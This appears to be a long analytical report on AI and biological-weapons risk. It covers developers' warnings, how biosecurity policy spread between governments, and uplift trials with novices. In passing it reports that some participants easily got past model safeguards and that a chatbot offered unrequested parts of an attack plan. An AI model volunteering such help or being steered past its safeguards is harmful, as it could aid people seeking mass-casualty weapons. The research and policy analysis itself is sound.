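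The events of 2025 don't fit well with the charge that AI developers' warnings about biological risk are marketing. A company trying to advertise a frightening product would be unlikely to say that it lacked definitive evidence of the danger, and filters that turn away paying biologists cost it revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic may still benefit from the publicity.

The second accusation is more plausible. In 2023 Amodei asked for tests of all new models, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, and for controls on chips that would preserve America's lead. He also warned that bad actors might repurpose powerful open models, and Anthropic's main competitors on price release such models. The September report that described the five cases also accused Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic would benefit commercially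 if Washington acted on these requests, warnings and accusations.

In 2023, Amodei told senators that strict testing standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary, an unusual request from a company that only wants to sell more. He also argued that a company has to build advanced models to foresee their risks, which may be right even though it suits someone who builds them.

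Axios also reports that Amodei said AI companies have little incentive to be honest about risks, given the money and power at stake. The profit motive could lead a company either to exaggerate a danger or to hide it, so only tests that the company doesn't control can settle whether a particular warning is true.

### Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers

France, Canada and China all have companies that build general language models, so they are the best test of whether having a developer is enough for a country to become concerned about AI-enabled biological risk.

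Mistral and Cohere signed the voluntary commitments that governments and companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish, by February 2025, the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Cohere published a safety framework on time that focused on risks to the businesses that buy its models. Mistral missed the deadline, but in July 2025 it signed the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, under which the makers of the most capable models assess biological risks, among others. Employees of both companies had helped write Peppin and colleagues' sceptical review.

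Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers before release, but set no threshold for biological risk. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other in Anthropic's test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons, though he didn't think it was dangerous yet. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and its test measured the model's safeguards, which don't show how concerned DeepSeek was about biological risk.

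As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published biological thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI regularly report how their models compare with those thresholds. The commitments of Mistral, Cohere, Alibaba and DeepSeek don't show whether these companies have tested their latest models for biological risk, and Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot don't show whether Moonshot has. A company may test its models without publishing the results, or publish them only in Chinese.

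The record is incomplete, but having an AI developer in a country doesn't seem to be enough to make biological risk a prominent concern there. Mistral has existed since 2023, and no French executive gave parliament a warning as prominent as Amodei's. This may be because models from companies like Mistral have usually been less capable than the best American ones, so their developers had less to worry about. In that case, developers' location could still explain the pattern, but only the leading developers would count.

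Business models may also matter. A company that sells access to a closed model can add filters and ban users, so it can announce a danger and a remedy together. A company that gives its model away can't take those steps after release, and if it announced that the model might help someone make a weapon, the obvious remedy would be to stop giving it away.

Company culture probably explains who spoke first. Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, and he and his co-founders left OpenAI partly to put more emphasis on safety. Location can't account for the difference in attitude between companies, because Meta was in the same part of California, under the same government, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, openly mocked fears of catastrophe.

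But culture explains less about what happened later. In February 2025, Meta published thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, published thresholds for biology. Neither company had Anthropic's history, but both had signed the Seoul commitments, so they were at least partly doing what they had promised governments.

The companies' influence may be clearest in what officials worry about. The researcher in War on the Rocks argues that the most important tools for designing a virus are specialised, cost a fraction as much to build as Claude or GPT, and would be little affected by slowing the big companies. If he is right, officials judging by the technology alone would focus more on biological design tools, which developers in dozens of countries make. American and British officials have talked mostly about chatbots, which the companies that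 briefed them sell.

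## How rules and institutions spread from country to country

American and British officials heard from each other as well as from the AI companies. When Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that it would work "in lockstep" with a new American institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. If governments follow each other this readily, a worry that began in one capital could have spread to others without officials there re-examining the evidence.

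Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, studied how free markets and democracy spread in the late twentieth century. They started by assuming that each government had decided for itself. A researcher has to show that this assumption is false before claiming diffusion, and similar policies aren't enough to show it. Gilardi (2016) treats growing similarity between governments as an outcome, and diffusion as a process that has to be studied separately.

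### Learning, imitation, competition and pressure

Officials learn when results abroad change their minds about what works. If this happens, later documents should cite those results, and more governments should adopt a policy after it has visibly succeeded somewhere. Simmons and colleagues warn that officials can learn the wrong lesson, because they can't study everything and rely on the examples and advisers most easily available to them.

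Officials who imitate another government pay more attention to that government than to its policy. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, compare this to a child who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did. Where officials imitate, their policies should contain copied names and phrases, often adopted before anyone knows whether the original policy works. In a study of how smoking restrictions spread among the 675 largest American cities, Shipan and Volden found that smaller cities imitated more than larger ones and that the effect of imitation was short-lived.

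Under economic competition, a government may relax a rule to stop investment moving to a rival, or adopt one that buyers seem to like, so its documents should contain arguments about jobs and markets. A stronger country can also pressure others, which political scientists call coercion, by attaching conditions to aid or trade or by exploiting its control of information. A policy that spreads this way should appear first in countries that depend on the stronger one.

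Governments find it unusually hard to learn from each other's policies in this field. A programme that tests AI for biological misuse succeeds if an attack doesn't happen, and foreign officials can't observe an attack that was prevented. Shipan and Volden faced a milder version of this problem with city smoking bans, which have no obvious measure of success. They reasoned that officials could take wide adoption without repeal as a sign that a policy worked. The American executive order on AI did badly by that standard, because it lasted less than 15 months.

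### Autumn 2023

Britain acted before the United States on testing AI models. In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for an expert taskforce. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute on 26 October, four days before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute on 1 November, while in London.

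The order ran to dozens of pages and gave deadlines to much of the federal government, so the speech can't have inspired it. Both governments were preparing for the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and both probably wanted something to announce there. In July 2023 seven American AI companies had already promised the White House that they would test their models for several dangers, including ways of lowering "barriers to entry" for biological weapons.

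The table gives the dates for both policies.

| Step | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First guidance on synthesis screening | October 2024 | October 2010 |
| Public money for a team to test advanced AI | April 2023 | no close equivalent |
| Announcement of a testing institute | 26 October 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
| Screening as a condition of research funding | none | announced April 2024, replaced November 2026 |
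| Removal of "safety" from the institute's name | February 2025 | June 2025 |

Biden's order was much more specific about biology than the British plans. Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the limit was 10²³, a thousand times lower (Federal Register, 2023). Biological design tools need far less computing than chatbots, so the general limit would have missed them. ESM3, a protein model that an American start-up released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, which is above the biological limit but below the general one. Both limits were provisional, and the commerce department was supposed to replace them with its own.

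Companies also had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made biological weapons easier for "non-state actors" to develop, acquire or use, though at first they did not have to run such tests. While imposing these requirements, Biden sought evidence about the risk. He told the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI could assist weapons development, with a "particular focus on biological weapons", and told the Pentagon to commission what became the National Academies' 2025 study.

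The British institute had no power to make rules. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed biological and chemical science among the areas to test, along with cybercrime, persuasion and disinformation. The examples of misuse in its introduction included chemical weapons but not biological ones. By early 2024 the institute had narrowed its work on misuse to two areas, one chemical and biological, the other cyberattacks. It chose these after consulting companies and academics, which fits the explanation based on where developers are at least as well as it fits copying from Washington.

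The summit carried a weaker version of the concern to other governments. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the European Union and 28 countries, including China, Brazil and Kenya. They said they were "especially concerned" about risks in areas "such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They didn't mention weapons, so a government could have signed while thinking mainly of laboratory accidents.

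### Copied phrases in European law

The best evidence of copying is in the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023. One of its recitals (clauses that explain a law's purpose) lists the dangers of the most powerful general models. The first, "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", repeats the Bletchley Declaration word for word.

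The next item on the Act's list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered". This closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. Both texts even omit the comma between "design" and "acquisition". The G7 wording resembles the promise that the companies had made to the White House in July. The borrowing was open, since the Act introduces the list as risks that "international approaches have so far identified".

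Shared wording can also come from an older common source. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, forbids countries to help "non-state actors" develop, acquire or use biological weapons. An arms control official in almost any country might use that term without having read anyone's AI policy. The phrase about barriers is more distinctive, and whole clauses are even more so.

A matching number is less likely to be a coincidence. California adopted Biden's general limit of 10²⁶ operations in its 2025 law on advanced AI, while the European Union chose 10²⁵ for its general limit. Neither adopted the order's separate, lower limit for biological models, so the part of the order most specific to biology doesn't seem to have spread.

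The Union added detail in July 2025 with a code of practice for developers of general models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the code as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Under the code, makers of the most capable models have to assess four risks. One is that a model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, and the drafters again wrote of lowering "barriers to entry". Biden's successor had revoked the American order by then, so European officials weren't simply following current American policy.

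They may have been listening to some of the same experts. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international survey of the evidence, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Anka Reuel and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the sceptical review by Peppin and colleagues, were involved in the code too. Simmons and colleagues use the term "epistemic community" for specialists who bring the same ideas to several governments. A European official persuaded by Bengio would be taking an idea from abroad without imitating the British government, but the final text would look much the same either way.

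### Seoul, the institutes and the science report

Governments explicitly named biological weapons at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union said severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not sign this statement.

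The institutes spread over roughly the same period. Japan opened one in February 2024, and Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed by the end of the year. In November 2024 ten members launched an international network in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists all of them except Kenya as participants in a smaller Bletchley session on testing. It is very unlikely that those nine reached the idea separately.

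Other countries copied the institute model more readily than the testing for biological risks. The network's early joint exercises examined how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak information or help with fraud and cyberattacks. The British and American institutes, however, jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude for biological capabilities in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the next month. A Japanese or Kenyan official who wanted to know about those models' biological risks before release would largely have depended on what the British and American governments chose to share. Simmons and colleagues count a monopoly on expertise as a possible means of pressure, but nothing suggests that either government used it to demand anything.

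The International AI Safety Report was the most deliberate attempt to help governments learn from evidence. Sunak proposed it in his October 2023 speech, taking the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments. The countries at Bletchley agreed, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Britain's institute, AISI, coordinates the work. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. An interim edition came out just before the Seoul summit, and full editions shortly before the next two summits.

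This arrangement gives a small country far more expertise than it could gather alone. But a summary can only draw on existing studies, and at first there were few. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues tabulated four studies of chatbots and biological attacks, three of which involved Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific. Thirty governments could all read the report and still be learning from the work of a handful of people. That is an efficient way to spread knowledge, but if those people were wrong, many governments would make the same mistake at once.

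### Synthesis screening

The United States adopted synthesis screening 14 years before any other country. A group of DNA companies agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and the American health department published guidance the next year. The policy is much older than chatbots, so AI only gave officials another reason for it. Biden warned in his 2023 order that AI could "substantially" increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA.

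President Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA, and told agencies to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The office published the framework on 29 April 2024, and Britain published its own guidance that October. The two governments ask suppliers for much the same checks and records, but only the United States planned to enforce them through research funding.

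British officials had more than five months to read the American framework before they published their own document, and they very likely did. The timing suggests that they learned from the framework or imitated it, but doesn't show which. The shared content is weak evidence for either, because they could have got similar ideas from the industry. The larger suppliers sell in both countries, and many already followed the 2009 procedure.

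In May 2025 President Trump told the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new policy came 18 months later, in November 2026. Meanwhile, members of Congress have tried to extend screening to buyers without federal grants. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced a bill to regulate DNA suppliers in July 2023, before the executive order, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced another in January 2026. Markey and Eshoo are Democrats and Cotton is a conservative Republican, so interest in screening survived the change of administration better than most of Biden's AI policy. The companies' letter of June 2026 supported the same idea.

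In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening in a biotechnology law. If the European Union adopts it, the EU could have a broader legal duty to screen than the United States or Britain. The location of AI developers does not easily explain New Zealand's screening initiative. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024 and could have picked up the concern through this kind of contact, though nothing in the declaration shows that it did.

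Competition could slow the spread of screening rules, because customers who dislike the checks can order from a country without them. The American policy partly reverses this incentive, because a foreign company that wants to sell DNA to federally funded American scientists will presumably need certification, whatever its own government's rules. Simmons and colleagues discuss "go-it-alone power", a large country's ability to change the situation for others by acting alone, leaving them little choice but to follow.

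### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later France hosted the next summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President Vance told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories endorsed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

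Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the text did too little to address national security. Some observers suspected Britain of following Washington anyway. A few days later Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, not bias or freedom of speech. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks".

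Gilardi notes that researchers can also study how the abandonment of policies spreads. Something like that may have happened in those months, since both governments dropped the word "safety" and the wider social concerns that went with it, though both kept their concern about biological risk. If British officials had merely borrowed that concern from Biden's order, it should have faded once the order was gone, especially as imitation tends to be short-lived. Instead, they made it a larger part of the institute's purpose and later spent much more on it.

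India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. Its main themes were people, planet and progress, and safe and trusted AI was one of seven working group topics. The United States reportedly declined to back the International AI Safety Report published shortly before the summit, although it had backed the previous edition. Governments that had learned of the biological danger through the summits now had fewer chances to hear about it.

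The United States has dropped most of the duties that Biden placed on AI developers. Companies no longer have to report models above either computing limit, and the federal institute tests models through voluntary agreements. A foreign government that copied current American rules would regulate DNA strictly and AI rather loosely.

### Separate reactions to the same models

Governments could have behaved similarly in 2023 without influencing each other. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and officials everywhere could see how quickly the technology was improving. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible for the new institute, called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks.

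Peppin and colleagues give a similar but less sympathetic account. They think a flurry of media reports about AI and biology, often featuring the heads of think tanks and companies, drew governments' attention. In their view, the order, the institutes and the summit texts had a common source, which led to similar policies.

This explains the timing of the first British and American moves fairly well. The two governments were working on the subject for months before the summit, and each learned of ChatGPT independently. But people in most of the world could use ChatGPT, so its release alone can't explain why these two governments reacted first. As Simmons and colleagues point out, governments still have to decide how to respond to a shock they all experience. Something about the United States and Britain must have made their officials more inclined to see a biological danger in ChatGPT, whether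 that was the companies nearby, the specialists funded by philanthropists, or the history of Soviet and Iraqi weapons.

The later cases are also hard to explain as separate reactions. A European drafter who had noticed the danger independently would be very unlikely to describe it in the exact words of the Bletchley Declaration, and the network's membership closely matches the guest list for one session at the summit. For Europe, Japan and the other countries that opened institutes, diffusion better explains what they wrote and built, though not necessarily how much they worry about biology.

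Contact didn't always lead a country to join the network in its own right. Germany and Italy both attended the Bletchley session on testing but joined only through the European Union. In its official response to the British institute, Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

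## What experiments show about help from language models

When Germany was "taking notice" of the British institute in November 2023, almost no experiments on help from language models had been published. None had compared people who planned a biological attack using a language model with people who had only the internet. Britain's taskforce, Biden's order and the Bletchley summit all came before the first such comparison was published, so published trials can't have started the official concern. Later trials may help explain why the concern lasted, and why some specialists never shared it.

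### The first studies

Much of the public argument in 2023 rested on the one-hour class exercise at MIT. Soice, Rocha and colleagues concluded from it, in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies such agents. That is a large claim to base on about a dozen students, none of whom tried any laboratory work.

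RAND's January 2024 study had a comparison group, which the MIT exercise lacked. As Peppin and colleagues describe it, 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models worked in groups on plans for an attack. RAND randomly assigned the groups to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then had the plans scored. Plans made with a language model did not score higher by a statistically significant margin. But 45 people working in groups produce far fewer than 45 plans, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect.

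OpenAI then tested GPT-4 on 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. Participants with the model scored slightly higher on average than those without it, but again the difference wasn't significant. OpenAI added that information alone isn't enough to create a biological threat, and that its study hadn't tested whether anyone could physically make one.

Peppin and colleagues say in their summary of this research that every study that used the internet as a comparison found a non-significant increase in risk. That slightly overstates their evidence, because one of the studies, Anthropic's test of Claude 3, found "minor uplift", and Anthropic hadn't fully reported whether the result was significant.

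These results were fairly reassuring, but neither government stopped testing models for biological risk. Officials may have ignored the evidence because they had already made up their minds. They also had a good reason to discount it, since GPT-4 was ten months old when OpenAI published its study and better models were on the way.

### Tests of the models themselves

A cheaper way to study the risk is to give a model an exam. The best-known exam is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, the Massachusetts non-profit. Its questions are about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it, the kind of practical knowledge that critics of the chatbot scenario thought novices would lack. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on the questions they attempted, while the newest models, as of spring 2026,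 scored between 55% and 61% without human help. According to METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

The experts' 22% looks worse than it is because each question offers several statements, and a person has to pick every correct one to get any credit. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and they could look things up but couldn't ask a colleague.

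The scores need other cautions too. SecureBio left explicitly hazardous material out of the test, so a high score shows skill at ordinary virology. Developers also don't always use the whole test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for questions without images, which excludes 172 of 279. (Hindustan Times puts the total at 322, so the two may describe different versions.)

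In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could reliably write laboratory instructions for making viruses and bacteria from pieces of genetic material. The same month, two RAND scientists showed that models already on sale could help with the hardest stage of assembling the genetic material of poliovirus. By then it was hard to argue that language models lacked the relevant knowledge. In February 2026 two American teams published experiments on the separate question of whether a novice could use it.

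### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology on eight sets of difficult problems to be solved on a computer. This team is different from the one that interviewed 130 specialists. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between access to language models and access to only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of these two conditions. Participants had 13 hours for the longest tasks.

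With language models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is a big effect, much bigger than anything in the 2024 studies. The headline result was that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer and exaggerates the difference in accuracy.

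Novices scored 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test without language models and 28% with them, which was above the experts' average. Novices with models also outscored experts, 41% to 31%, on a test about human pathogens that specialists had selected for their potential use in weapons. Experts still scored higher on molecular biology.

The models made no clear difference in one set of tasks, a long virology design problem. Novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, a language model may help a novice mainly by finding and sorting the right information. But the organisers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

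The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which is more awkward for the idea of uplift. On LAB-Bench, a standard set of biology questions, the best model scored 60% and the assisted novices scored 42%. Participants in this kind of study can do well by copying out an answer, but they can't do that when the task is to keep cells alive.

The study has weaknesses. The group that answered the written questions was very small, and some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice wouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues also state that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting past safeguards, but in their fuller account they write that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Some may have had difficulty and not mentioned it.

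### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. Earlier trials of laboratory work had involved about ten people or had been much shorter.

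The participants had five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the organisers used only harmless materials and kept the steps separate. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The main question, which the team registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three.

Only four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) finished the core tasks. If two more people with models had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate, so the result can't show that the models made people less likely to succeed. It can't show that the models were useless either, because it is compatible with anything from a cut in the success rate of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times.

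The organisers had expected far more successes. They chose the number of participants assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language model group would finish. Superforecasters and subject experts predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so its finding of "no significant difference" does not show that there was no difference.

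After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues did a further analysis that combined results from all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill. They estimated that language models raise the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so this analysis doesn't establish uplift. It does give about an 85% probability of some benefit, and a tripling of the chance of success looks unlikely.

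People with language models also got further on average in every task, and they grew cells about six days sooner. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes these results as a positive trend, which seems fair.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of this trial, also built a model of epidemic risk that assumed AI would raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus by 10 percentage points. For the three core tasks together, he and his colleagues estimated a factor of 1.32, with an upper limit of 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, these factors would add about 2 and 9 percentage points. Both are below the 10 points his model assumed, although undergraduates making a harmless virus are an imperfect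 stand-in for graduates making influenza.

#### Why the models didn't help more

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation, and the participants' ratings give it some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model, probably because a video can show hand movements. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to language models came to think less of them, while those without access increasingly believed they were missing out.

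Tacit knowledge doesn't explain the results very well. Growing cells is supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. The language model group fell behind in finishing the DNA assembly, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Joe Torres, another senior author, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". According to a November 2026 notice in Homeland Security Newswire, SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier, because the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

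The difference matters for predicting the next trial, because a model that gives better advice could remove the second barrier without affecting the first. The participants used models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Four more models with stronger biology skills were released before the results were published, and Torres thought they were less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. Active Site planned a follow-up trial for later in 2026.

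Conditions in the trial were also easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a laboratory, materials and legal permission, which most attackers would lack, and their models' safety filters were switched off. But they had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of the language model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the model. A determined person might learn to use the models better.

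The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their risk estimates moved closer together after they saw Active Site's results and each other's forecasts.

The two February studies don't really contradict each other. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares them and suggests that language models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. A reader who is worried about the risk can accurately cite the first study, and a reader who doubts it can accurately cite the second.

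### Help for people who already know biology

Novices may be the wrong people to test. Someone with a biology degree can more easily notice a bad answer and ask a better question, and Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London thinks such people might gain more from a language model.

Anthropic's own tests partly support this. Biologists with doctorates who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology than those who had only the internet. But every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The evaluators also found that the models tended to encourage unworkable ideas, and one evaluator wrote that Mythos had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure".

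Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, argues that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. The argument is strong for novices but weaker for a trained scientist working slightly outside her speciality, and it becomes less convincing as the advice improves.

Some people who test models for the companies are more alarmed. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the New York Times that a chatbot had given him parts of an attack plan he hadn't asked for, with a "deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling". Relman is well qualified to judge whether the answers made sense. But his test had no comparison group, and his alarm doesn't show what someone with less expertise could do with the answers. The companies replied that the information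 was already public.

### The sceptical review of 2024

Peppin and colleagues' review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, appeared in December 2024 and remains the fullest published case for doubt. Its 13 authors worked at the following places:

- Stanford, Princeton and MIT in the United States (five authors)
- The University of Cambridge and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, in Britain (three)
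- Cohere in Canada, or its research arm (three)
- Mistral AI in France (one)
- Ashoka University in India (one)

So eight of the 13 worked at American or British institutions, and four of the other five worked for AI companies.

The review examined two claims about the danger. The first was that language models help people find information and plan an attack. The review argued that the studies showed no significant gain over the internet, and that information is only an early step in an attack. The second claim was that biological design tools help people make something new and dangerous. The review argued that these tools were unreliable outside simulations, that good training data was scarce, and that only well-resourced experts could use the tools. It concluded that harm was a future risk, not an immediate one. It also said that dismissing the possibility altogether would be "irresponsible",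 though people who cite the review as a debunking tend to leave this out.

Later results have weakened the first reply more than any other part. Zhang and colleagues found large gains over the internet on computer-based tasks, although none of those tasks was to plan an attack. In January 2024, the US biotechnology commission had given a related reason for its doubts, that language models offered nothing beyond what was already online. That may have been true, but information that is online can still be hard to find and put together. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio on the difference between getting an assembled answer and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". The novices in Zhang's study who had only the internet got about one answer in 20 right, which somewhat supports his point.

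Peppin and colleagues' point about the rest of the chain has held up much better. Active Site's trial is the closest public test of it, and the models' large advantage on exam questions shrank to a small, uncertain one in the laboratory. The trial also meets much of their demand for proper comparisons and realistic conditions.

Their view of what models offer experts now looks dated. They cited OpenAI's statement that its o1 model gave biologists no new knowledge. A year later, OpenAI claimed in *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) that GPT-5 had devised new changes to a common method of copying DNA that made the method 79 times as efficient. OpenAI sells GPT-5, so outside confirmation would be welcome, but the claim concerns a real laboratory procedure rather than an exam.

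The reply about design tools is also out of date, now that scientists have used AI to design working viruses and language models can operate some of the tools. Peppin and colleagues expected the shortage of data to make progress slow and irregular, but it was faster than that. They were right that someone would still have to make what the tools designed in a laboratory.

### Doubts about the attacker

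Other American doubters have put less weight on what the models know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued at a Washington event in 2024 that governments should find out what biological models can do in a laboratory before regulating them. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* reports that Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security responded by calling for listening to the developers about their next models, and pointed out that automated laboratories could reduce the skill an attacker needs. Both positions were reasonable, and they differed mostly on whether to act before the evidence arrived.

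By September 2026 there was much more evidence, and Drew Endy still thought chatbots had added fairly little to the risk. According to the summary on enikos.gr, he expected this could change as models built specifically for biology improve.

The biosecurity practitioners Abi Olvera interviewed for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* think germs make bad weapons, because nobody can aim them or control when they spread, and protecting one's own side would reveal the plan. For nearly any purpose, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes all of these easier to plan too, so it gives an attacker little reason to switch to biology. Steph Batalis of CSET makes a similar point in Transformer's article, saying that having the skills doesn't necessarily lead to wanting to use them. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine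 every year, and almost none of the recipients have attacked anyone.

Dario Amodei answers that skill and murderous intent have rarely occurred in the same person, and that AI could give the skill to people who have only the intent. The argument about bombs doesn't fully address this, because it assumes an attacker who weighs the downsides and wants a controllable result, and a few people might want an uncontrollable one. The disagreement depends mainly on how many such people there are, which trials of language models can't measure.

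Practitioners also disagree about how many people could already misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that between 6,000 and 10,000 people in American universities have the skill and equipment to do so, while Michael Montague, another specialist, put the number at 40 to 70. They differed mainly over how hard it is to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, and whether anyone would notice a colleague using the laboratory at night. If Montague is right, even substantial help from language models might add only a few dozen people, but on Sharkey's numbers it could add thousands.

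In a later article, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera adds an argument from arithmetic. A plan with seven steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time, so help with a few steps leaves the odds very low. This is right if AI helps with only one or two steps. But if AI raised the chance of success at every step from 50% to 60%, the plan's overall chance would be about three and a half times as high, at nearly 3%. This possibility matters in practice because the trial in Cambridge found signs of slightly better progress at almost every step.

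Olvera thinks the public hears too little of the practitioners' view because practitioners work in laboratories and government agencies, while advocacy groups have an incentive to concentrate on the worst cases. She may be right, but readers have to trust that the practitioners she spoke to are typical. Some who do speak publicly are more dismissive than those she spoke to. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* argues that dismissive biologists leave the country vulnerable, and names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both know AI and virus design, as examples. The author, also a researcher, takes a middle position, arguing that AI already beats experts at some design tasks but can't invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without supplies that governments could control.

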